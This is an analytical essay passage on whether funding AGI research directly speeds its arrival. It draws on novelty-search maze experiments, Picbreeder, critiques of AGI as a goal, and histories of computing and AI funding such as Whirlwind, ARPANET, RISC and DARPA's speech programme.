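Lehman and Stanley built two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the hard one, a robot has to go a long way in the wrong direction before it can reach the goal. They compared novelty search with two other versions of the same algorithm: a goal-driven one that scored robots by their final distance from the goal, and one that scored them at random. They also tried the hard maze with two of its outer walls removed.

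| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty search | Goal-driven search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

The medium maze result matters as much for funding as the more famous hard maze result. In the medium maze, goal-driven search took about three times as many attempts as novelty search, but it always succeeded, while search using random scores failed almost half the time. The measure of progress was therefore useful in the medium maze but not in the hard maze, where goal-driven search did about as well as chance. This supports the claim that the measure was uninformative in the hard maze, but not that aiming for the goal was worse than choosing at random.

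The walking robot had no finish line, so the researchers compared how far it got in 15 simulated seconds. Across 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for goal-driven search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from goal-driven search walked 6.8. Only three of the 50 goal-driven runs got beyond four metres. More than 40 per cent of the goal-driven runs produced robots that took fewer than four steps, probably because a robot that lunges forward and falls scores better than one that topples over when it has just begun to swing its legs.

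Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not reward improving a solution once one has been found, so they suggest using it to find a rough answer and goal-driven search to refine it. In a later experiment they describe, rewarding novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal gave more exact solutions. This resembles Vannevar Bush's view that the concentrated war effort used knowledge that undirected research had built up.

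Novelty search also relies on someone knowing what kind of novelty matters. Lehman and Stanley described robots by where they ended up because the task was to get somewhere. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. For a funder, the equivalent is probably to choose a field such as AI and fund variety within it, rather than novelty of every kind.

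### Breeding pictures

The idea for the book came from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group built at the University of Central Florida. A visitor picked the most appealing of a set of computer-generated images, and the site bred a new set from it. Visitors could publish what they found, and others could continue from there. In an announcement by the university, Stanley said that the most impressive images were almost never what their makers had been trying to get. He said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 130*) that people who arrived wanting a particular picture, such as an apple, would probably fail, and that many found the site frustrating.

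One well-known image, a skull, emerged after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose them were not trying to produce a skull.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same software could find such images when given them as targets. For each of six images from the site, they had the program repeatedly select whatever looked most like the target. Each image got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population ten times the size used on the site. The program reproduced the simplest image in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. It never reproduced the skull, a butterfly, or an abstract pattern that had originally taken only five generations. Even for the two easiest images, the networks it found were more complex than the originals,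 with about 20 functions instead of six or seven.

The program compared images pixel by pixel, which is a crude way to judge whether something looks like a skull. But Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would make things worse, because it would score the crescent and the doughnut even lower. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a more accurate test of closeness to AGI would fix the problem.

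But the comparison is uneven, because Picbreeder's users never had to find a skull. Woolley and Stanley picked their targets from images the site had already produced, and they admit that evolving the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. If somebody had named the skull as the target on the first day and let the users explore freely, they would almost certainly have failed too. Woolley and Stanley answer that a search deserves credit for regularly producing interesting things, whether or not it can reach a chosen target. That might be a sensible standard for a national science agency, but a funder who wants AGI wants the search to reach that target, or at least something recognisably like it.

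In FoAM's extracts from *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman conclude that nothing, even novelty search, can reliably reach a particular ambitious target. So they advise people to stop insisting on a particular result. Step 3 of the argument against direct funding requires that a funder who spends more broadly will get AGI sooner, but they don't promise that.

### What Stanley and Lehman recommend

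In the book's final chapter, *Case Study 2*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) argue that the goal of human-level AI has misled the experts who pursue it. AI researchers judge a paper by whether its method performs well or has good theoretical properties, and they treat either as a sign of progress towards that goal. Stanley and Lehman see no reason to think that AI differs from other innovation in this respect, and they propose criteria that don't depend on progress towards an objective. Elsewhere in the book they favour "interestingness", roughly whether an idea opens up new possibilities.

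They advise science funders to worry less about consensus. A proposal that every reviewer likes may only repeat what the reviewers already believe, while one that divides them may contain a promising idea. According to the extracts that FoAM collected, they want only some of the money to go to proposals that divide reviewers. Stanley was still complaining about grant applications a decade later. OSV's *The Trap of the Objective*, a conversation with him, lists them among the things that kill innovation.

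A funder could follow this advice and still spend everything on AGI by backing the AI projects that experts disagree about most. In 2007, Ben Goertzel's company would presumably have qualified, and neural networks might have too. Many of these projects would fail, as Stanley and Lehman would expect.

### Whether research is like a maze

Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, because robots could keep reaching new places outside the maze without learning anything about getting through it. Goal-driven search did no better in that maze. The book also describes tests on hundreds of random mazes, in which both methods failed more often as the mazes became more complicated, but goal-driven search deteriorated much faster. A large number of possible behaviours is not enough to defeat novelty search, which still solved the ordinary hard maze when Lehman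 and Stanley described each robot with 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search seems to need an environment that makes pointless novelty difficult, and research is not such an environment. It is easy to do something in AI that nobody has done before and nobody will ever use, so a funder who paid for novelty alone would be paying for work like that.

Another objection is that measuring progress has often worked very well in the history of AI. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Position*, although Lehman is a co-author. They write that from about 1987, the US defence research agency DARPA and other large funders moved the field away from arguments about the nature of intelligence and towards shared datasets with automatic scoring. Researchers could then compare methods directly and build on whatever worked.

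They complain that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax". In biology, an exaptation is a trait that evolved for one use and later serves another, such as the ear bones that were once jaw bones. A research idea can also prove valuable for a later use, but only if someone keeps working on it while it scores badly. In machine translation, for instance, researchers tried neural networks as early as 1997, but statistical methods dominated the benchmarks until the mid-2010s.

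It is hard to say how much the benchmarks held back neural translation. It also needed faster computers, more data and better training methods, and once it had them, the benchmarks quickly showed that it was better. A funder who had ignored the scores in 1997 and put a fortune into neural translation might have sped it up only a little. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they also ask for several kinds of evaluation, protected venues for work that can't be compared on a shared test, and longer-term funding.

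The most basic objection is that a maze is a poor model of a research community. Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts on average to solve the hard maze, which is fine in a simulation but far more than any field can carry out when each attempt is a research project. Researchers can also work out why something failed, read about each other's failures, and deliberately accept worse results for a while. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* defends the comparison by pointing to technology, mathematics and art, which have advanced as a whole without a single fixed goal. That is true, but many of the people who advanced them had goals of their own.

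The comparison works better for a whole field than for one laboratory. Lotfi and colleagues quote Benjamin Recht, who calls machine learning "a massively parallel genetic algorithm" that concentrates on goals where small improvements are possible. If he is right, thousands of intelligent people can together behave rather like a goal-driven search, because they all need to publish better scores.

A laboratory can aim at AGI without judging every intermediate result by how close it looks to AGI. Lehman and Stanley wanted their robots to get through a maze, and they succeeded by rewarding something other than progress towards the exit. Someone who had paid them to solve the maze would have spent the money well. Their experiments are therefore evidence against judging every result by its apparent closeness to the goal. That evidence counts more against a mission-oriented programme with rigid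 milestones than against an AGI company whose investors leave it alone.

### Open-ended search with language models

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) calls stepping stones the dominant theoretical framing for open-ended discovery, a search that keeps producing new things without a final goal. POET, a well-known successor to novelty search, invents new tasks alongside the programs that solve them, so a solution to one task can become the starting point for another.

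Language models can improve such a search in two ways. First, they can produce the variations. Older algorithms made random changes, but a language model can read a few existing solutions and write a similar one. Second, they can rate how interesting the results are. Novelty search measures only how different two behaviours are, while a model trained on human writing can predict to some extent which differences people care about. This could help with the maze that has no outer walls. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) uses models that handle both images and text to replicate Picbreeder, the example this argument began with.

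The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) argues that people who use language models to propose scientific ideas have treated the task too much like a reasoning test with right answers. It recommends borrowing from novelty search and its successors, because scientific questions change as evidence comes in.

This work strengthens the case for open-ended search as a method, but it gives much less support to the case against funding AGI directly, and may even weaken it. If programs can collect stepping stones, an AGI company can explore by buying computing time, and depends less on lucky accidents in other fields. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* also proposes going beyond stepping stones by defining progress as the appearance of reusable parts and rules for combining them. If that worked, researchers could measure progress without requiring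 early results to resemble the final one.

Stanley still has doubts about systems that developers train directly towards a target. In his conversation with OSV, he discusses the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, which is roughly that such a system can give the right answers while being internally disorganized and hard to build on. The bloated copies of Picbreeder images are an early example. But developers have built a great deal on language models, which they train mainly to predict the next word, so any such disorganization hasn't yet stopped progress.

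### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) opposes the goal for different reasons. It argues that people disagree about what AGI is and haven't shown that it is worth wanting. Of the six "traps" it describes, the "goal lottery" is the most relevant to funding. This occurs when luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks scientific, engineering or social merit. One example it gives is OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. It also cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition might suit an investor, but a philanthropist funding AGI could end up paying for something quite different from what they intended.

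"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" uses the term "generality debt" for relying on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it should do. Without that decision, a funder can't easily check what the money has bought. The paper also raises the concern that unequal resources exclude people from setting goals. Current AGI projects depend on enormous amounts of compute, so the few companies that can afford it have a large say in what everyone else works on.

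Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals and to divide compute more evenly among them. Despite the apparent conflict, this fits reasonably well with Stanley and Lehman's advice to drop objectives. Picbreeder as a whole had no goal, though many of its users had their own. Specific goals also tend to be more modest, and so less deceptive.

It is less clear whether specific goals would prevent the mistakes they describe. They recall that the AI industry once committed fully to expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, while deep learning was neglected. But companies mostly bought expert systems for narrow, well-defined jobs, so a field can crowd into one method even when AGI isn't its goal. The episode is still a good argument for spreading money across several methods.

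They also consider the view that AGI would be a good goal if people defined it better, for example by setting out levels of capability as engineers do for self-driving cars. They admit that they can't rule this out, but they argue that people like AGI as a goal largely because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

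Someone could accept all of this and still expect funding AGI research to bring AGI sooner. Concentrating compute in a few companies may harm the rest of AI research and still be the fastest way to reach AGI. The paper's argument is mostly about whether AGI deserves the money. A funder who has already decided that it does will find little reason there to think the funding will fail.

### How far away AGI is

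In the extracts from FoAM, Stanley and Lehman say that setting a goal and following it "still makes good sense" when the goal is only a stepping stone away. The strength of their case against funding AGI therefore depends on how far away AGI is.

In a GPT-4-era episode of the podcast Thinking Machines, Lehman described the question as whether a goal is "within striking distance". A cave dweller who wanted a laptop, he said, should have forgotten about it and done basic science, perhaps for thousands of years. He thought AGI might already be within striking distance, or might need new algorithms or hardware, and that nobody could be sure. He allowed that more data and compute might be enough, but he still favoured trying a variety of approaches, because some would turn out to be unforeseen stepping stones.

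He also mentioned that many AI researchers once mistakenly believed that programs which reasoned with symbols were on the path to AGI, and looked down on neural networks. People in a dead end can feel very close to their goal, just as robots in the hard maze could stop right next to the goal with a wall in between.

But robots in a dead end stop improving, whereas scaling up AI models had reliably improved results for years. By mid-2026, Lotfi and colleagues report, models had largely saturated the leading benchmarks, scoring near the top with little room to improve. The benchmarks may be measuring the wrong things, and some abilities may not improve however much the scores do. Still, AI progress looks more like the medium maze, where following the score was slow but worked every time, than like the hard one. Stanley and Lehman's argument is a weaker reason not to fund AGI directly now than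 it was in 2015, when nobody had a method that kept improving across so many tasks.

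## How major computing advances arose

Stanley and Lehman's vacuum tube example concerns the first electronic computers. Later advances are better documented, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) covers many of them. The council advises the US government on science, and its committee of engineers, historians and other specialists studied how federal funding had affected computing. Five of the report's cases are especially useful for comparing what funders wanted with what they got. A sixth, the programming language LISP, began as a tool for AI research and later influenced much of computing.

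### Whirlwind and SAGE

In 1944 the US Navy wanted a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft, because each new design needed its own computer. Jay Forrester, who led the computing side of the project at MIT, realised that the analogue computers of the day would be too slow to keep up with a pilot. By early 1946 he had decided to build a digital computer instead, and to make it general enough for many other jobs. His cost estimate rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million. By 1949 the machine, called Whirlwind, took up nearly 65 per cent of what the Office of Naval Research spent on mathematics. The office doubted that Whirlwind still had much to do with its mission and planned to cut the yearly budget from $1.15 million to $250,000, and the Navy never got its simulator.

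The Air Force saved Whirlwind after George Valley, an MIT physicist looking for a way to defend the country against Soviet bombers, saw that a real-time computer could help to track them. Whirlwind became the basis of SAGE, a system of 23 centres that combined reports from radars and other sources so that operators could follow aircraft on screens. The Air Force opened the first centre in 1958 and the last in 1963, at a total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then Americans feared missiles more than bombers, so SAGE was out of date almost as soon as it was complete.

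Whirlwind's most valuable result was probably core memory, which stores each bit in a tiny magnetised ring. Other laboratories were storing data as pulses of sound travelling through mercury, which was too slow for Forrester. He tried vacuum tubes that held data as electric charge, but they were expensive and unreliable. He then came across a new magnetic material and began work on core memory. By 1953 Whirlwind used no other kind. By 1958 core memory had replaced every other type, and it stayed dominant until 1973. According to the National Research Council, MIT earned $25 million in royalties from it, more than the $17.4 million that the Navy and the Air Force together had spent on Whirlwind.

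Core memory shows the role of serendipity, but also the value of a practical goal. According to the National Research Council, it drew on materials research but came mainly from Whirlwind's need for fast, reliable memory. A scientist studying magnetic ceramics for their own sake would have had less reason to invent it. But a funder who held Forrester strictly to the original goal of building a flight simulator would have stopped him long before 1953.

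### Time-sharing and the ARPANET

In the 1960s, a mainframe's power rose roughly with the square of its price. Ten people who pooled their money could therefore buy a computer a hundred times as powerful as any of them could afford alone. Time-sharing let them all use it at once by switching between their programs so quickly that each person seemed to have the whole machine. Even with all ten working, each would have about ten times the power of a computer bought alone, minus the power used for switching.

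The National Science Foundation paid for the design of an early time-sharing system at MIT, which was running by 1961. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who headed DARPA's new computing office, then chose MIT for a much larger effort, Project MAC, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. He justified it to the military as research on command and control, but he wanted people to work with computers interactively. By the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe offered time-sharing. The argument against direct funding depends on what the funder was aiming at, which in this case depends on whether Licklider or the Pentagon counts as the funder.

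Project MAC also built an ambitious operating system called Multics, with help from General Electric and Bell Laboratories. It eventually served 300 people at once at MIT, but Bell withdrew in 1969 because a commercial product was still years away. Some of Bell's researchers, frustrated by how complicated Multics was, wrote Unix, a much simpler system that ran on cheaper computers. By the late 1970s, Unix had become the favourite of computing researchers.

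Robert Taylor, who took over Licklider's old office in 1966, started DARPA's next big computing project because he thought the agency was buying too many similar, expensive computers for its contractors. He proposed a network, ARPANET, that would let researchers in one place use a computer in another. It relied on packet switching, which breaks a message into small pieces that each carry the destination's address and can take different routes. This suits computers because they communicate in bursts, and a telephone line held open between two of them would be idle most of the time. Taylor recalled that some engineers at Bell Laboratories told him flatly that it wouldn't work.

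DARPA signed the contract in December 1968, and four sites were connected within about a year. In 1972 Ray Tomlinson, who worked for the contractor, adapted a program for sending messages between users of a single computer so that it worked across the network. E-mail quickly became far more popular than anyone had expected. The council is inconsistent about whether the network let researchers share computers, as Taylor had wanted. One chapter says it eventually did, while another mentions only "a few experiments" in sharing.

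The National Science Foundation later built a larger network for universities. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau created the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory in Geneva, to help physicists exchange information. They released its document format in 1991. The last restrictions on commercial use of the internet ended in April 1995, more than 26 years after DARPA's contract.

### Databases and processors that IBM didn't sell

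Relational databases and reduced-instruction-set (RISC) processors both started at IBM, which was slow to sell them because it already made money from other products.

Programmers using 1960s databases had to spell out how to get from one record to the next. In 1970, Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM, proposed that users should only have to say what they wanted. A shop could ask for every customer in Leeds who had bought a chair, and the system would work out where to look. But IBM had a successful database of the older kind, which had grown partly out of work for the Apollo programme, and declared it the company's only strategic database product. An IBM team did build a prototype of Codd's system, but management was unconvinced.

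In 1973 Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong at Berkeley began building their own relational database system, Ingres. They had first raised money for a geographic data system for the university's economists. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned Stonebraker down because they were already supporting database research elsewhere, but the National Science Foundation and three military agencies, including another in the Navy, gave him modest grants. Ingres never had more than five or six programmers at a time. The team gave away about 1,000 copies of the code, and several of its members later started or joined database companies. Oracle, then a young company, learned of IBM's query language from IBM's publications and sold a product that used it before IBM released its own in 1980. The National Research Council thinks relational databases would probably have reached the market without Ingres,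 but later.

RISC processors use a small set of simple instructions, each of which ideally takes one clock cycle. Because the instructions are short and regular, the processor can start one before it has finished the last. IBM developed the idea in an experimental computer called the 801, but worried that it would hurt sales of its mainframes. DARPA then paid David Patterson at Berkeley and John Hennessy at Stanford to develop it further, under a chip research programme that began in 1978. Sun Microsystems licensed Patterson's design, and Hennessy and his colleagues founded a company to sell theirs.

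DARPA's chip programme had the broad practical goal of making computers much more powerful, through new designs as well as by packing more parts onto each chip. Much of the detail came from researchers' own proposals. The programme also ran MOSIS, a service that combined many researchers' designs into a single manufacturing run and returned finished chips in four to ten weeks. Few universities could afford to make their own chips, but with MOSIS a student could design a processor and test it within a term. The number of projects using the service rose from 258 in 1981 to 1,880 in 1989. The early RISC chips were among its first users' designs, but MOSIS helped anyone with a good idea for a chip, whether or not DARPA had thought of it.

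Richard Nelson argued that companies with many products have more reason to fund basic research. These two cases complicate his argument, because such a company is also more likely to own a product that an unexpected result would threaten. An outside funder may therefore do the most good by paying for ideas that a company has already had but doesn't want to sell.

### LISP

LISP spilled over in the opposite direction, from AI to the rest of computing. In 1957 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky set up an AI project at MIT through an informal deal with the head of a military-funded laboratory. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch in return for helping to supervise some mathematics students. McCarthy's team began implementing LISP the next year.

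Most programs of the time did arithmetic, but AI researchers wanted programs that could handle logical formulas, proofs and plans. McCarthy's language, LISP, represented all of these as lists, which could contain other lists. Programmers couldn't easily predict how many lists a program would make or how long it would need them, so LISP had to find unused memory and reuse it automatically. Programmers in other fields had the same problem, and many later languages, including Java, also manage memory automatically. The National Research Council argues that LISP became influential because AI researchers were attacking unusually hard problems and had to invent general tools to solve them.

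This seems right, but it supports funding AI in general more than funding it to reach AGI. The military's small investment in machine intelligence greatly benefited programmers. A funder who cared only about AGI would want to know how much LISP advanced AI itself, and today's leading AI systems are not written in LISP.

### Surprises and practical aims

The five cases involved different amounts of surprise:

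| Project | Practical aim | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlwind | A flight simulator | Missed its aim, but produced core memory | 14 years until core memory replaced its rivals |
| SAGE | Defence against bombers | Worked, but mattered less than its effect on the computer industry | About 9 years from Valley's first proposals to the first centre |
| Project MAC | Interactive computing | Succeeded, and led indirectly to Unix | About 12 years until most mainframes had time-sharing |
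| ARPANET | Shared use of expensive computers | Succeeded at least partly, but e-mail mattered more | 4 years to e-mail, 26 to an open commercial internet |
| Ingres | A working relational database | Succeeded | About 7 years to widespread sales |
| RISC | Faster computers | Succeeded | Under 10 years to commercial workstations |

Most of these times are close to 10 to 15 years, the typical time for an idea to become a billion-dollar industry according to University of Washington course slides.

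Some research took much longer to reach its main use. Mathematicians studied one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, before anyone realised they could be the basis of a new kind of cryptography. Douglas Engelbart demonstrated the computer mouse in the 1960s with funding from DARPA and NASA, but graphical interfaces did not become common on personal computers until the 1990s. Ordinary computers took 20 years to become fast enough for the mathematics behind speech recognition.

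The funders of Ingres and RISC paid for better databases and faster processors and got them, which counts against the view that important advances usually come by accident. Whirlwind, SAGE and the ARPANET produced large surprises, but they were also attempts to build something that somebody needed. The five projects are evidence against setting narrow targets, because Whirlwind would have failed if the Navy and the Air Force had insisted on a simulator, but they are not good evidence against directing research at all.

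However, a valuable by-product isn't necessarily valuable to its funder. The Air Force's funding of SAGE helped IBM much more than it helped protect the United States from missiles. IBM earned more than $500 million from the project and applied what it learned to an airline reservation system. Similarly, someone who funds an AGI project might get an invention as useful as e-mail without bringing AGI any closer.

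### What made the funding work

According to the National Research Council, having several independent funders seems to have helped in almost every case. The Air Force took over Whirlwind when the Navy lost interest, and Stonebraker found funding after two agencies had refused him. Funders also had different strengths. The National Science Foundation paid for a small time-sharing system that DARPA then expanded, while DARPA developed the ARPANET and the MOSIS service before the foundation opened similar services to many more universities. A single AGI funder can't easily reproduce this advantage by spending more, because it comes from researchers being able to apply to other funders.

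DARPA's managers also had unusual freedom. Many were researchers on leave from universities for about two years, and a manager with a good idea had to persuade only two people, the head of the office and the head of the agency. Managers set a broad direction, gave large multiyear contracts, and let researchers decide most of the details. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed SAGE, had similar freedom. Norman Taylor, one of SAGE's designers, recalled that the team built a very large memory without asking the steering committee, using "a pocket of money that was for advanced research."

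The council's remaining lesson is that fundamental research gave engineers ideas to use, and building large systems showed researchers which problems they still had to solve. Engineers built the first ARPANET switches before anyone had a full theory of how such networks should behave, and their experience then gave theorists something to explain. This pattern is more complicated than Vannevar Bush's, in which basic research comes first.

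DARPA had less freedom after 1969, when Congress briefly required military research to have a direct military purpose. Some managers just rewrote their project descriptions, but the council believes the change in mood made defence research more short-term for years. In the 1980s DARPA went further with its Strategic Computing programme, which set schedules for breakthroughs.

### How much the history proves

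The council chose its detailed case studies partly because committee members knew the subjects, and it calls its examples only "seemingly representative". Nearly all of them were successes. Showing that flexible managers make programmes succeed would also require knowing how many failed programmes had flexible managers. DARPA's chip programme offers a little evidence, because the managers who funded RISC also funded several new kinds of parallel computer, many of which worked but sold badly. The Defense Department ran a second chip programme at the same time, with stricter rules about military relevance and publication. The council compares the two programmes' rules but not their results.

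The committee also had close ties to the people it studied. The National Science Foundation paid for the report, with help from two professional computing societies. One member was a retired official of the Office of Naval Research. Another, Charles Seitz, had built one of the parallel computers in DARPA's chip programme, and the report quotes his praise for MOSIS. The committee included historians and an economist, and the report describes some projects that went badly, so dismissing it as lobbying would be unfair. But few members had much reason to conclude that the money had been wasted.

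Even a neutral committee would have found federal money behind most advances, because the government supplied about three-quarters of the funding for computing in the 1950s and had paid for roughly 70 per cent of university research in computer science since 1973. Most academic advances would therefore trace back to a federal grant even if federal grants were no better than any others. Step 1 of the argument against direct funding has the same weakness.

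Like Hindsight and TRACES, the later reports have the problem of starting from successes. Since 1995 the council and its successors have published a diagram known as "tire tracks", whose lines connect research in universities and companies to the large industries that followed. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) extended it to show effects on other parts of the economy, such as farming and health care. The Computing Community Consortium (2012), which represents computing researchers, called the diagram "a great way to tell our story", and people have used it in presentations to Congress. The 2020 report says it is hard to predict which research will produce benefits quickly. That supports a mild version of step 2, the claim about unpredictability, but a funder who misjudges the timing can still choose the right field.

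People disagree most about what would have happened without federal funding. An article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, asserts that without federal support the internet as we know it "would simply not exist". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* suggests that it might have come anyway, since researchers in several countries were working on similar technology. The second view seems more plausible for networks in general. Donald Davies developed packet switching independently in Britain, and by the mid-1980s hundreds of thousands of IBM employees were using a private network for e-mail. Without DARPA and the National Science Foundation, though, the world might have had several incompatible commercial networks for much longer. The council admits that history can't settle such questions. The Federation of American Scientists (2026)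 similarly complains that the field still can't say what research funding in general produces compared with the alternatives.

David Patterson, the Berkeley researcher who worked on RISC, estimates that public money for his research returned 10,000 times as much to the US economy and 1,000 times as much to the government, according to *The Innovation Engine* (2026). He illustrates this with five "home-run" projects, including RISC and RAID, a way of making several cheap disks work as one. Other estimates are far lower. AEI's *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* cites economists who put the benefits of research and development at about $5 for every dollar. A speaker at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Returns to Federal Investments in the Innovation System* (2017) estimated the rate of return on federal basic research at about 30 per cent.

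Choosing the best projects explains some of this gap, but probably not all of it. If one grant dollar in 20 did as well as Patterson's and the other 19 produced nothing, the average return would still be 500 to one. The rest may depend on how much of an industry's value one credits to the research behind it. IBM had already invented RISC, and the companies that sold it spent a great deal of their own money. If RISC would otherwise have reached the market five years later, Patterson's grants deserve credit only for those five years of benefits.

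## Government programmes that aimed at machine intelligence

The funders of RISC and Ingres wanted better processors and databases. Governments have also funded research on machine intelligence itself, sometimes with almost no conditions and sometimes with detailed targets and deadlines. If direct funding fails because funders try to steer the research, the programmes with the most detailed targets should have done worst.

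### Dartmouth and the first AI laboratories

The first grant for "artificial intelligence" came from a charity. In 1955 John McCarthy, the mathematician who later designed LISP, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that researchers could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The foundation's officers were sceptical but gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' salaries and expenses, while companies paid for their own researchers.

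The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a chapter of its history of computing funding, reports that two of the participants, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, already had the Logic Theorist by the summer of 1956. This program proved theorems in mathematical logic, and many people regard it as AI's first success. The US Air Force had paid for almost all of the work through RAND, a think tank. The Rockefeller grant probably just brought the field's founders together a little sooner, though at $7,500 that may have been excellent value.

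Much larger sums followed after 1962, when DARPA (then ARPA) opened its computing office. The office concentrated its AI money on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and let the researchers decide how to use it. At MIT, about a third of Project MAC's $2.3 million a year went to AI, with few specific objectives. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, quote Newell recalling the arrangement at Carnegie Mellon: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with."

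This is about as close as any government has come to paying researchers to pursue machine intelligence by whatever methods they like. It turned AI into a discipline with its own laboratories and graduate students. Researchers at a fourth centre, the Stanford Research Institute, built a robot called Shakey, and some of their work on planning and machine vision proved lasting. But programs of the time worked only in small, artificial settings. Salisbury (2020) writes in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that moving wooden blocks around a table did not translate into moving cargo around a freight yard.

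Funding without conditions didn't guarantee variety in research either. Roland and Shiman describe a worry that a few well-funded laboratories could set the direction of the whole field, because their members also had the most influence over journals, meetings and fellowships.

### Demands for practical results

Congress soon repealed the Mansfield Amendment, its rule about military purpose, but the Defense Department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. The three main universities the agency funded still got nearly as much AI money as before, but in return they had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

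In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, attacked the field in a survey for Britain's research council. He argued that its successes really came from modelling work in more traditional disciplines, which is close to step 1 of the argument against direct funding. He criticised robotics especially harshly. An American panel then raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. It is unclear how much Lighthill influenced this. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said Lighthill's report had no effect in the United States.

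George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, had more direct influence. He wanted researchers to tell him in advance what would count as success and how he would know they were making progress. He recalled that a delegation of AI researchers told him his job was to get the money to good people and ask no questions, which he considered irresponsible. At the start of the 1970s, about 60 per cent of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40 per cent to applied. Under Heilmeier, the proportions roughly reversed.

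### The speech programme

By then DARPA was already running an AI programme with a numerical target. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who headed its computing office, started a five-year project to get computers to understand continuous speech, at $3 million a year. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it, and the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had publicly ridiculed people who thought it was possible.

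The programme was mission-oriented, but it did not quite fund AGI research directly, because understanding speech is a narrower goal than machine intelligence in general. It is still a good test of whether AI researchers can work to a target.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people about a restricted subject. Five main groups took part, and Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target:

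| | Target | HARPY, after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Mistakes about what the speaker meant | Under 10% | 5% |
| Calculation for each second of speech | About 300 million instructions | Roughly a tenth of that |

On a computer running a million instructions a second, the target allowed five minutes of calculation for every second of speech, and HARPY needed about 30 seconds. HARPY answered requests to find documents, which is much easier than following ordinary conversation, but the target had never required anything harder.

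DARPA nevertheless ended the programme without funding the five-year follow-up that Roberts had planned. Nobody had settled the details of the tests beforehand, and some, including managers at DARPA, concluded that the researchers had missed their goals. J.C.R. Licklider, the computing office's first head, thought they had met the main ones but had not produced an impressive device. Others have blamed DARPA for imposing short-term milestones on an immature field. HARPY's results suggest that the milestones were reasonable and that the mistake was failing to agree on how to test whether they had been met.

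### How statistics took over speech recognition

Most of the teams tried to build knowledge of language into their programs. In Carnegie Mellon's HEARSAY-II, separate parts of the program handled things such as sounds, words and grammar. Each part wrote its hypotheses to a shared database, the "blackboard", where the other parts could use them. The blackboard design was influential in AI, but the method that came to dominate speech recognition used much less knowledge of language.

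That method was the hidden Markov model. A listener wants to know which sounds a speaker intended, but a computer can observe only measurements of the sound wave. The intended sounds are therefore "hidden". The model contains two kinds of probability: the chance that one sound follows another, and the chance that a given sound produces a given measurement. Researchers estimate both from recordings instead of writing rules. If the hidden sounds are s₁, s₂, s₃ and the measurements are a₁, a₂, a₃, the probability of the whole sequence is

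P(s₁)P(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁)P(a₂|s₂) × P(s₃|s₂)P(a₃|s₃),

where P(a₁|s₁) means the probability of the first measurement if the first sound was s₁. The program uses such products to work out how well a string of words, W, would explain all the measurements, A. It then chooses the words for which

P(A|W) × P(W)

is largest. P(W) is how likely people are to say those words at all, which the program can estimate by counting how often words appear next to each other.

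Suppose a driver says "turn right" in a noisy car and the last word sounds slightly more like "light". Using invented numbers, the probability of the sound measurements is 0.5 if the word was "light" and 0.3 if it was "right". But after "turn", the probability of "light" is 0.001 and that of "right" is 0.05. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each word, which gives 0.0005 for "light" and 0.015 for "right". It chooses "right", which is 30 times as likely, without using any information about driving.

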